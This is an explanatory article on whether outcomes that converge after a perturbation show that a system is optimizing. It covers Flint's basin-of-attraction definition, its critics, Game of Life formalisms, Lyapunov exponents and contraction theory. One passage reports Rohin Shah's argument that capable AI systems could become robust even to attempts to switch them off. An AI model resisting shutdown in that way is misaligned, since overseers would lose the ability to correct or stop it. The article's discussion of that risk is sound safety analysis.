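# Convergence of Outcomes Under Perturbation as a Test for Optimization

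## What the convergence test claims

Convergence under perturbation is a proposed test for whether a system is steering toward an outcome. Someone disturbs the system, lets it continue, and compares the outcome with the one it would have reached undisturbed. If the two are nearly the same, the claim is that the system was steering toward that outcome. If a small disturbance leads to a quite different outcome, the system was only amplifying whatever influences reached it.

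The convergence test takes its vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. It addresses a question philosophers have long argued over, which is what it means for a process to have a goal. More recently, the question has been studied in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical definitions of agents and what they pursue. For instance, in *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to end in a small set of configurations from many starting points, despite perturbations. Part of the appeal of such a test is that an observer can apply it to a tree or a thermostat as readily as to a person, without first deciding whether the system has intentions.

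### Affecting an outcome and steering it

If someone opens a window at midnight in a house with a thermostat, the room cools, the thermostat switches the furnace on, and at seven in the morning the room is at about 20 degrees, much as it would have been with the window shut. Flint gives a contrasting example. If someone moves one ball a few inches on a billiard table while the balls are bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement than they would have otherwise.

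The hand on the billiard table has a large effect on the outcome. It doesn't steer the outcome, because a slightly different nudge would have produced yet another arrangement, and nothing about the table favors one of these over the rest. (A player who could calculate all the rebounds would be another matter, but then the player would be doing the steering.)

We can test whether something affects an outcome by changing it and seeing whether the outcome changes. Testing whether it steers the outcome means leaving it in place, changing other things, and seeing whether the outcome stays the same. The researcher Daniel Filan raised the example of a person's liver as a problem for definitions of optimization. The liver has an enormous effect on the person's income, since the income would stop without it. But if the person's employer goes bankrupt, the person looks for another job, while the liver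 functions as before.

### The terms

The state space of a system is the set of all configurations it could be in. Describing the heated room's state may take only the temperature, while describing the billiard table's takes the position and velocity of every ball. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given start, such as the room's temperature falling and recovering overnight. A perturbation is a change imposed on the system's state, such as moving a ball, or on its surroundings, such as opening a window. It can happen at the start or during the run.

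The outcome variable is the feature of the final state whose spread the experimenter measures across perturbations. In the house, this was the temperature at seven. The choice of variable can change the test's result. Had the experimenter measured the fuel burned overnight, the open window would have made a big difference, and the thermostat would have seemed not to counteract it. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, makes this point about control systems in general. They hold the quantity they sense steady by varying their output to oppose each disturbance, so an observer who measures the output, or some side effect of it, will miss the control.

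Whether runs converge can depend on which outcome variable is measured, as a simulation by Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) shows. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, they studied moving patterns in Lenia, a grid whose cells all update by the same local rule, and blocked the flow of information from small patches of each pattern. Many of the patterns recovered their normal shape, but some of those ended up traveling in nearly the opposite direction. These runs converge if the outcome variable is shape but scatter if it is heading.

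An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. The bottom of a valley is an attractor for a ball rolling in it with friction. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle of states. For example, a pendulum clock started with a swing somewhat too wide or too narrow settles into the same repeating swing.

A target set is the small set of states toward which someone claims a system is steering. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, with a target set of roughly 35 to 40 degrees Celsius. A target set is part of a hypothesis about the system's purpose or goal, so it may differ from the system's attractors, which are the states where its trajectories actually end up. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives an example with controllers that have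 learned from reward to move across a grid to a chosen cell. Because the grid is finite and each controller's preferred move from each cell is fixed, every starting cell must eventually lead into an attractor. That attractor may be the chosen cell, another cell where the controller gets stuck, or a loop it never leaves. Runs from different starting cells can therefore converge without reaching the chosen cell.

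Contraction means that perturbed trajectories end closer together than they began, as with two balls released at different points in the same valley. Amplification means that the differences between trajectories grow, as on the billiard table. Some systems do neither. A satellite given a small push moves into a slightly different orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one, but the effect of the push doesn't compound either.

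### A one-variable example

All three kinds of behavior appear in about the simplest system there is. Its state is a single number x, and at each step the rule is

next x = a × x

for some fixed number a. Start one run at 2 and another at 10, so that they begin 8 apart, and apply the rule five times. The difference in starting points plays the part of the perturbation, and the value of x after five steps is the outcome variable.

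| Step | Gap if a = 0.5 | Gap if a = 1 | Gap if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8 | 60.75 |

If the two runs stand at x and y, one step takes them to ax and ay, which multiplies the gap between them by the size of a. After n steps the gap is |a|ⁿ times what it was at the start. With a = 0.5 that factor is 1/32 after five steps, and both runs are close to the attractor at 0. With a = 1.5 the factor is about 7.6, and the runs have reached roughly 15 and 76. (Real amplifying systems can't keep this up forever. Two billiard games can differ by no more than the size of the table.)

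The final difference also depends on when the push occurs. If the push of 8 comes after the third step, with only two steps remaining, the final difference is 2 for a = 0.5, compared with 0.25 after an early push, and 18 for a = 1.5, compared with 60.75. An experimenter who pushes late and measures soon afterward will therefore underestimate both the contraction of one system and the amplification of the other.

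The gaps also don't show where the runs are going, so what the outcomes converge on has to be found separately. If the rule becomes next x = 0.5 × x + 10, every run approaches 20 instead of 0, but the gaps are still exactly those in the a = 0.5 column, because the added 10 cancels when one run is subtracted from the other.

### Where the idea came from

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), contrasted iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles they press against the card forever, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. James concluded that the lover has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely, while the filings have a fixed path that may or may not get them to the end. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed negative feedback as the mechanism of purpose. In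 negative feedback, the remaining distance to a goal controls what the system does next, as in a target-seeking torpedo but not a gun. They distinguished it from positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, which adds to the incoming signal without correcting it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the paper as originating in wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific explanation* (1953), treated the variety of circumstances under which a system can still attain its goal, which he called plasticity, as the mark of goal-directed behavior. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports a closely related definition from Ernest Nagel, in which a plastic system can reach its goal by different pathways and from multiple starting points.

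The strength of the feedback exactly determines the coefficient a in the one-variable rule. If x is the distance from a goal and the system removes a fraction k of that distance at each step, the remaining distance is (1 − k)x, so a = 1 − k. Removing half the distance at each step gives a = 0.5, and applying no feedback gives a = 1. Positive feedback that increases the distance by half at each step gives a = 1.5.

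### Does convergence imply targeting?

The claim at the top of this section combines two conditionals, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. One is that if perturbed runs end in the same place, the system was targeting that outcome. Targeting means steering an outcome toward a target set, rather than merely influencing it.

Whether a system converges is always relative to a list of disturbances, as James's examples show. Air bubbles released at different points on the bottom of a pail of water all reach the surface, so they converge with respect to starting position. They fail only when someone inverts a jar of water over them, which traps them underneath it. A frog in the same position explores, swims back down, and gets out around the rim. The frog can absorb a wider range of perturbations than the bubbles can, but an experimenter who never thought of the jar would have found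 no difference.

People can observe the same convergence, even a striking one, and disagree about what it is evidence for. James describes a standard experiment in which a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that this must be purpose, because a mere trigger mechanism would keep moving the same leg. But James also notes how machine-like the frogs' movements are, and he reports that other writers thought mechanism alone produced the usefulness of reflexes.

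Researchers still disagree about whether convergence is enough for goal-directedness. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, counts a goal as a kind of attractor, while Nagel wanted a definition that would exclude a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. *A Matter of Time* (2026) allows that a system may compensate for perturbations and return to an attractor without any anticipatory organization of its own, so convergence alone does not establish targeting if targeting requires anticipation.

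### Does targeting imply convergence?

The other question is whether a system's outcomes must converge when someone disturbs it, if the system is aiming at something.

Rosenblueth and colleagues give two reasons for doubt, although they were arguing for the feedback account. They describe a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction the other way, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses. In the one-variable rule, this is a system that removes two and a half times the error at each step, so a = −1.5. The gap between two runs then grows from 8 to 60.75 in five steps, as it does for a = 1.5, even though this system responds to its error in the right direction at every step. Their human parallel is a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth. The patient's hand swings more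 and more as the glass gets closer, until the water spills, but it would be odd to say that the patient wasn't trying to drink.

The other reason is speed. A frog strikes at a fly too fast to correct the movement by sight once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify such strikes as purposeful behavior without feedback, which is slightly at odds with their remark that all purposeful behavior may be considered to need negative feedback. They require a signal from the goal at some time, and here it comes before the strike. If the fly moves before the strike, the frog adjusts, but if it moves halfway through, the frog misses. Whether the frog passes the test therefore depends on when the disturbance arrives, even though its aim is the same.

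It is difficult to say what would count as a counterexample to either conditional. To show that something converges without aiming, or aims without converging, one has to know whether it is aiming by some means other than the test. Okasha observes that the twentieth-century analysts mostly took this knowledge for granted. They treated their judgments about which processes are goal-directed as data that a definition had to fit, and he doubts that they were entitled to. In the case of the patient and the glass, one can check independently by asking the patient. For a marble, a headless frog or a pattern on a grid, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how the thing works inside or what happens when someone disables part of it.

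## Optimizing systems as basins of attraction

There may be no independent way to tell whether a marble or a headless frog is aiming at anything. One response is to define optimization by convergence instead of treating convergence as evidence of it. Alex Flint does this in *The ground of optimization*, where he calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction toward a small target set, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He sets aside whether the system also needs intentions.

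### The parts of the definition

One of Flint's examples is a team of people building a house. The basin of attraction consists of all the arrangements of able builders and usable materials from which the house would get built. The target set, which is tiny by comparison, consists of the arrangements in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. If someone knocks out a few walls overnight, the builders repair them in the morning, so the system is still heading for the same target set. But an optimizing system can also be pushed out of its basin, which Flint describes as dying. This happens if someone scrambles the site so thoroughly that it no longer contains any builders, and then no house will get built.

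The optimizing system includes everything involved in the process. Flint imagines sealing the builders into a chamber with food, lighting, a power source and the blueprint, and he treats everything inside as a single physical system that tends to turn into a house. We would normally call the builders the engine of optimization and the house its object, but Flint's definition doesn't require this distinction. He contrasts it with an earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measured optimization by how unlikely it is that an outcome the agent likes at least as much as the actual one would have arisen spontaneously. To apply Yudkowsky's definition, one must first identify an agent with preferences.

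Flint also uses "target set" and "attractor" for the same thing, so a system can't miss its target. If a controller on a grid keeps getting stuck in a cell other than the one its designers chose, it is an optimizing system for the cell where it gets stuck.

### Overwriting the square root of two

Flint's first worked example is a short program that calculates √2. The program holds a running estimate x and tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. That expression is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. At each step the program calculates the slope of the expression at the current estimate, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope:

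next x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

It starts at 1, where the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. It stops when the slope has practically vanished.

Suppose someone pauses the program partway and overwrites the estimate. The next step calculates the slope at the new value and goes downhill from there. Every later estimate changes, and the program may need more steps, but given enough time it still arrives at √2. As Flint points out, this is unusual for software. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or give a wrong answer.

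Close to √2, the slope is about 16 times the remaining error, so each step removes about 1.6 percent of the error. The program then behaves like the one-variable rule with a = 0.984, and the error halves about every 43 steps.

Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, which isn't quite right. Applying the rule to a few overwritten values shows why:

| Overwritten estimate | Estimate one step later | Where the program ends up |
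|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | Stops at once, at 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 30 | −77.8 | Nowhere: the estimates grow until the computer can't store them |

If the program starts at 0, it stays there because the slope is zero, even though 0 is a local maximum of the function it is minimizing. If it starts at −1, it finds −√2 instead of √2. If it starts above about 22.4, each step overshoots and lands even farther out on the other side. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin has edges, as Flint says elsewhere in the essay that all basins do. He also conceded, when a commenter asked about the last digit, that most numerical algorithms are not quite as stable as he had claimed.

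### Balls, trees, billiards and satellites

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system under Flint's definition. It ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone changes its position or speed along the way. But if someone turns the ball into a cube, it won't keep rolling.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop an unaided ball, but a capable robot will lift the ball over it. The target set is unchanged, and the ball now reaches it despite more kinds of disturbance. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball at the weak end. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change will keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley.

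For the tree, Flint considers a sealed block of soil and air 100 meters on each side. From any state with a living tree, even just a seed in the ground, the block tends toward a state with a tree of maximum size. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree grows into a different shape but still reaches full size. Even if someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. So the runs converge if the outcome variable is the tree's size, but not if it is the exact arrangement of the branches.

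A billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimizing system, at least when the outcome is the balls' final arrangement. Flint finds no way to disturb the system without changing that arrangement.

His treatment of the satellite is inconsistent. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Later, he lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a kind of attractor made up of a repeating loop of states that all belong to the target set. His first position seems right. In the usual sense of the term, nearby trajectories converge to a limit cycle, as when a pendulum clock returns to its regular swing after a small push. An idealized satellite stays in a neighboring loop after a push, and there is no more reason to call the original loop the target than the new one.

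A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, noted that drag and the pressure of sunlight gradually bring real satellites down. If the target set is wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite is an optimizing system much like the ball in the valley. Many satellites also carry rockets that hold them in a chosen orbit. If that orbit is the target set, the rockets are part of the optimizing system and drag is a perturbation. These roles reverse if the target set is wreckage.

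### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan argued against a different kind of definition, which says that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A cap on a bottle of water meets that condition, since the water would otherwise evaporate or spill, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski and admits that it isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky could reply that the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan's liver example is harder to dismiss. The liver is a complicated organ, yet it seems wrong to say, as the definition implies, that it is optimizing its owner's bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later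 argued that such definitions also exclude some optimizers, because their goals would have been achieved at least as well without them.

Flint excludes the bottle cap for two reasons, which he says are equivalent. The water ends up in the bottle only if it is already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if a molecule gets out, the cap does not bring it back.

The Johns Hopkins researcher objected that Flint had obtained this result by choosing a narrow basin. If the bottle stands in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out, all the molecules in the room will eventually be in the bottle, whatever basin Flint specifies. This is a fair complaint about how Flint presents the example, but his second reason still holds. An observer doesn't choose the basin but finds it by putting molecules outside the bottle and watching where they go. They end up inside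 with the one-way cap but not with an ordinary one.

A harder case for the requirement of a small target set is an AI that guards a particular chess position but loses interest once anyone disturbs it, which a commenter on Flint's essay offered as a goal the definition would needlessly exclude. If the state space covers only the chessboard, the AI is like the bottle cap, because the basin and the target set are both that one arrangement of pieces. The two differ only if the state space includes the rest of the room, so that someone walking toward the board is a perturbation the AI can respond to. A commenter on Filan's post made a similar point with a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and is determined to stay on its bottle, which it would do under far more circumstances than an ordinary cap.

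Flint declines to answer the question about the liver. He treats the person and the economy together as an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance, and the liver as a part without which the system would fail. He thinks asking which part is doing the optimizing is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body in balance. He had asked only whether it optimizes income, and the answer was no.

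Flint's definition can capture some of this distinction if we take the liver and the bloodstream as the system. Some disturbances to the blood's chemistry fade because the liver responds to them, but the liver doesn't respond to a fall in the bank balance. However, this result applies only to the smaller system and doesn't settle what the liver is doing within the larger one.

Filan also wanted a definition that programmers could check against a controller's code before running it, because they might train a controller without realizing that it does optimization of its own, possibly toward something they don't want. With Flint's definition, programmers can sometimes work out the basin of attraction from the code, as with the square-root program, but for most systems they have to run or simulate the system to find it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that met this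 need.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects, one of which is robustness. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which a system can be perturbed and still tend to reach the target set, and how large a perturbation it can absorb along each. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone changes critical bits of its software.

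Duality is the extent to which one can separate the engine from the object, which is easy with a robot that moves a vase around and impossible with a tree. Flint considers the tree's DNA as a possible engine, but every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Highly dualistic systems can usually tolerate large disturbances to the object but only very small ones to the engine. One commenter wondered whether this difference could be used to locate the optimizer inside a system, but then gave a counterexample, an AI that keeps working when one of its servers fails. Flint agreed that duality is not a good sign of whether a system contains something like an AI.

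Retargetability is how easily a small change to a system can give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require making the same genetic change in all of its cells at once.

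The square-root program is also retargetable. Changing the sign of the step size makes it climb instead of descend, and it then approaches 0 from any start between −√2 and √2. The new target is as definite as the old one, but its basin is smaller.

Another commenter noted that it also matters which part of the system is changed. Turning up the dial gives a heating system a higher target, and so does tampering with the temperature sensor so that it reads too low. Tampering with the furnace is less likely to work. If the furnace gives off less heat, the thermostat runs it for longer, and the room still reaches the old temperature unless the furnace has become too weak.

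### A formal version in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar give exact definitions of robustness and retargetability in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

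Krakovna and Kumar chose this setting partly because nothing in it comes labeled as agent or environment. Both are patterns of cells. To find out how a pattern p would behave in different surroundings, they take another state of the grid, called a context c, and paste p into it with a one-cell border. The result, c(p), is the starting state. A property P is a set of states of the whole grid, and serves as the target set. A run achieves P if it is in P at some step. Their definition is then:

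p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) achieves P.

The basin of attraction for p and P is the largest set of contexts for which this is true. Only the starting state varies, but this still allows disturbances during the run, because a context can contain something that will collide with p later.

In the Game of Life, the equivalent of the ball in the valley is an eater, a small pattern that destroys an incoming glider and then returns to its original shape. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. If the set of contexts C contains only gliders heading for the eater, every run ends with the eater alone on the grid. The gliders can start at any distance, so infinitely many contexts lead to the same final state. The eater's robustness is still narrow because, as a commenter pointed out, it works only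 on gliders that arrive along a particular diagonal.

The glider is like the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old path. The block, a two-by-two square of live cells, is like the bottle cap, because it stays as it is until something disturbs it. Unlike the bottle cap, though, the block can repair the loss of any one of its four cells. The empty corner has exactly three live neighbors, so the cell reappears at the next step. However, a live cell placed next to the block can destroy it. Pasting p into a context always puts p there intact, so the formal definition captures the repair only if the context includes something that will remove the cell.

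Krakovna and Kumar originally listed the empty grid as an optimizing system as well. One or two stray live cells die out at the next step, so the grid becomes empty again from many starting states. They then noticed that the same is true of the empty space around any finite pattern. For example, a stray cell placed far from a block dies and leaves only the block. By this criterion every finite pattern would be an optimizing system, which they thought was not very interesting, so they added a correction. The block contributes nothing to this result, since the stray cell would have died without it, whereas the eater does contribute something, because without it the gliders would fly on forever.

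The correction shows that the sizes of C and P matter. A pattern looks more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller. If P is loose enough, the definition is trivial, because any pattern is perfectly robust for the property of being on the grid at the start. Krakovna and Kumar considered several measures of size, including the number of states in P and the length of the shortest program that describes it, but found none that was clearly correct.

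They call a pattern retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is some set of contexts C such that, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within C. One example is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid. Another is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, and calculates a particular function. Changing its input changes its output. They suspect that retargetability may make a pattern less robust, since a context might happen to cause the same small change.

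Robust patterns seem to be rare in the Game of Life. A commenter familiar with it wrote that changing anything in a pattern typically sets off an explosion that leaves random debris, and that whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell was still an open problem.

### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed *The ground of optimization* and argued that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant in the definition. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, then a perturbation that keeps the system in the basin can't prevent it from getting there. Without the phrase, the definition is the ordinary one of an attractor.

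This is correct if the basin covers everything that someone might disturb and the system has unlimited time afterward. If we know only that a ball released from rest anywhere in the valley reaches the bottom, we still have to check what happens when someone kicks it. Time is also often limited. Flint himself suggests a version of the definition with a deadline, because any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. With a deadline, a perturbation can leave the system inside its basin and still make it miss the target. For example, if someone overwrites the square-root program's estimate with 3 when ten steps remain, the program finishes at about 2.42.

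### Target sets and utilities

Kosoy also thinks target sets are too crude. A state is either in the set or not, whereas a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is, allows for degrees. Flint's own example of a person trying to make money illustrates the problem. He notes that the bank balance has no upper limit, so the person is aiming for an ever-higher balance rather than a fixed set of states.

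Flint had discussed the same issue with a commenter who gave the example of someone trying to travel as fast as possible. He agreed that the definition can't handle this. But he was reluctant to replace the target set with a ranking of states, because for any system we can invent a ranking on which whatever it does is an improvement. The commenter replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing further happens, and the only ranking that fits is one that treats all states as equal. Flint accepted this and came to think that a version with rankings might be possible, if someone could find a measure of how tightly the system's behavior is constrained relative to the size of its basin. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that a definition based only on the order of states, with no measure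 of how much better one is than another, is quite limiting.

A related problem is how to decide whether a target set is small. Flint says that the universe as a whole tends toward maximum entropy but is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all of its possible states are at or near maximum entropy. The relative size of the target set depends on how one counts states. One commenter imagined adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. If each variable has two possible values, it doubles the number of states in the basin without enlarging the target set. Ten of them make the basin 1,024 times as large without making the system better at anything.

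### A solver that works in one step

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the definition requires a process that takes time. Suppose a program has to find the x that makes (x − 3)² smallest. It could use algebra, setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero to get x = 3. This looks like optimization, but it involves no initial guess and no series of estimates that get closer to the answer.

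Flint found the case fascinating but asked why a definition shouldn't involve time. Wentworth answered that the problem of finding the best x doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to. Some algebraic solutions contain iterative steps, such as computing the square root in the quadratic formula. Wentworth replied that the iteration solves only a subproblem, and the program as a whole still doesn't approach its answer gradually.

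The solver fails the test even if we treat the sequence of physical states the computer goes through as its trajectory, which is the level at which Flint insists on describing programs. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 partway through, the program will answer 4, and nothing later in the calculation will correct it. The solver can handle many different problems, but only if they are in place before it starts. In this respect it is like the frog that aims accurately at a fly but can't adjust once it has begun to strike.

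### Learning and the breadth of the definition

Kosoy's most serious criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, while an optimizing system only has to reach the outcome in one world. The definition therefore covers runaway global warming and also pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection. Kosoy argues that these risks need very different solutions from AI risks, so a concept that groups them together is of limited use for thinking about AI.

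Flint had already accepted a similar example. Asked whether adding a big black hole to a galaxy turns the galaxy into an optimizing system, he said that it does, much as a ball rolling down a hill is one. He added that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, so his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. He and Kosoy therefore seem to agree about which systems the definition covers, and disagree more about what it is useful for. Flint thinks that optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world, whether or not they are agents. Kosoy replies that Flint gives no example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, only the example of a tree.

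Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, found the definition useful for restating the case for concern about AI. In Shah's version, an AI solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system with the task's target set. The AI performs better if the system reaches that set faster and more robustly. As people apply AI to more valuable tasks, these systems will become robust to more kinds of perturbation, possibly including attempts to switch them off. That would be dangerous if the target set were not what people wanted. Shah couldn't find a way to express in these terms whether an AI is trying to do what its users want, and Flint agreed that it is very hard to say much about intentions from the outside.

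## Measuring whether nearby trajectories approach or separate

Mapping a basin of attraction means running a system from many starting states. It takes much less work to start two runs a tiny distance apart and track the gap between them. But the gap can grow for a while even if the system always reaches its target, and it can shrink for a long time even if the system never settles down.

### Lyapunov exponents

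A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows or shrinks. If the gap is D(0) at the start and D(t) at time t, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

(1/t) × ln(D(t) / D(0))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The Lyapunov exponent proper is the value that this expression approaches as t increases without limit. A negative exponent means contraction, and a positive one means amplification.

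For the one-variable rule, next x = a × x, the finite-time exponent is ln |a| after any number of steps. It is −0.69 for a = 0.5, zero for a = 1, and 0.41 for a = 1.5. The overshooting controller, with a = −1.5, also has an exponent of 0.41, so the exponent doesn't distinguish that controller from an amplifier.

The finite-time and long-run values agree here only because the rule multiplies every gap by the same factor. In most systems the factor depends on the current state. For a rule with one variable, the finite-time exponent is then the average of the logarithms of the factors along the trajectory, as *Convergent Chaos* (Pradas, Pumir and colleagues, 2017) shows.

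The square-root program, for example, multiplies a tiny gap at the estimate x by 1.008 − 0.012x². This factor is 0.984 near √2, where gaps shrink, and 1.008 near 0, where they grow. If one run starts at 0.1 and another at 0.2, the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.37 over the first 250 steps, then shrinks to about 0.03 by step 500 as both runs approach √2. The long-run exponent is ln 0.984, or −0.016, but someone who stopped the test at step 250 would have concluded that the program amplifies gaps.

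Waiting too long causes a different problem in amplifying systems. In a bounded system such as the billiard table, the gap eventually stops growing while t continues to increase, so the calculated exponent falls toward zero even if the system is chaotic. Hartl (2003), in *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations*, describes a remedy. The program starts two runs with a small gap between them, for example 10⁻⁸. Whenever the gap reaches 10⁻², the program records the growth factor and moves one run back to a distance of 10⁻⁸ from the other, keeping the direction of the gap. The exponent is the sum of the logarithms of these factors and of any growth factor since the last reset, divided by the total time.

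A system with several variables has as many exponents as variables. A tiny ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid over time, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of its axes. The largest exponent usually matters most for the convergence test, because a push in a random direction almost always has some component along the fastest-growing axis, and that component eventually dominates.

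### Contraction theory

The exponents describe behavior near a particular trajectory. Contraction theory, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out in 1998, gives a condition under which all trajectories of a system approach one another. Mathematicians had obtained some closely related results in the 1950s.

Suppose the state x is a list of variables and changes at the rate f(x). Let J be the Jacobian matrix, which records how the rate of change of each variable depends on each of the others and on itself. A tiny gap δ between two trajectories then changes at the rate Jδ, and its squared length changes at the rate

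δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row, or a matrix on its side. The largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is the fastest proportional rate at which any tiny gap can grow at that state. If this number is at most −c everywhere, for some positive c, every tiny gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct).

This also covers runs that start far apart. Between their two starting states, we can place a row of other runs along a straight line, each starting a tiny distance from the next. All of these gaps shrink, so the chain connecting the two original runs gets shorter. The two runs can't be farther apart than the length of that chain.

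The chain has to stay where the condition holds. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that it will if the region is convex and no trajectory leaves it. For the square-root program, the equivalent condition is that the factor 1.008 − 0.012x² lies between −1 and 1, which holds for positive estimates between about 0.82 and 12.9. Runs that start in that range stay there, so they all approach one another. Runs that start between 0 and 0.82 also reach √2, but some of them move apart first. A system can therefore take every starting state in a region to its target without contracting throughout that region, at least when contraction is measured by ordinary distance.

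### Temporary growth and the choice of distance

A system with two variables can behave in this way even if it multiplies gaps by the same matrix everywhere. Suppose the gap between two runs is x in one variable and y in the other, and each step gives

next x = 0.5x + 10y

next y = 0.5y

Left to itself, each variable would lose half its gap at every step. But the gap in y also feeds into x, with a factor of 10. If the experimenter perturbs only y, by 1, the following happens:

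| Step | Gap (x, y) | Ordinary distance | Finite-time exponent | Weighted distance, \|x\| + 40\|y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | – | 40 |
| 1 | (10, 0.5) | 10.01 | 2.30 | 30 |
| 2 | (10, 0.25) | 10.00 | 1.15 | 20 |
| 3 | (7.5, 0.125) | 7.50 | 0.67 | 12.5 |
| 5 | (3.125, 0.031) | 3.13 | 0.23 | 4.38 |
| 8 | (0.625, 0.004) | 0.63 | −0.06 | 0.78 |

The ordinary distance between the runs stays above its starting value until step 8. After that the runs keep converging, and the exponent approaches ln 0.5, or −0.69. An experimenter who measured the outcome at step 3 would report that the system had amplified the push more than sevenfold. If the push of 1 had been to x instead, the gap would have halved at every step.

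The last column shows the same gaps with differences in y weighted 40 times as heavily as differences in x. By this measure the runs approach each other at every step. One step turns |x| + 40|y| into at most 0.5|x| + 30|y|, which is no more than three quarters of the previous distance. So the system is contracting in the weighted distance but not in the ordinary one.

Lohmiller and Slotine's theory allows for this by replacing the squared length δᵀδ with δᵀMδ, where M is a matrix, called a metric, that sets how much each direction counts and may vary from state to state. The system is contracting if every tiny gap shrinks at a steady exponential rate in some suitable metric. According to *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010), such a metric exists whenever all trajectories converge exponentially, even if the ordinary distance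 between them grows at first. Failing to find contraction in one metric is therefore weak evidence against convergence.

Without limits on this freedom, nearly anything would count as contracting. For example, under the amplifying rule next x = 1.5x, runs that start at 2 and 10 reach roughly 15 and 76 after five steps. But if the distance between x and y is defined as the difference between 1/x and 1/y, it falls from 0.4 to about 0.05, because this measure gives less and less weight to differences between numbers as they grow. To rule this out, *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* requires the metric to stay within fixed multiples of the ordinary one. The weighted distance in the table meets this requirement, since it is always between 1 and about 40 times the ordinary distance.

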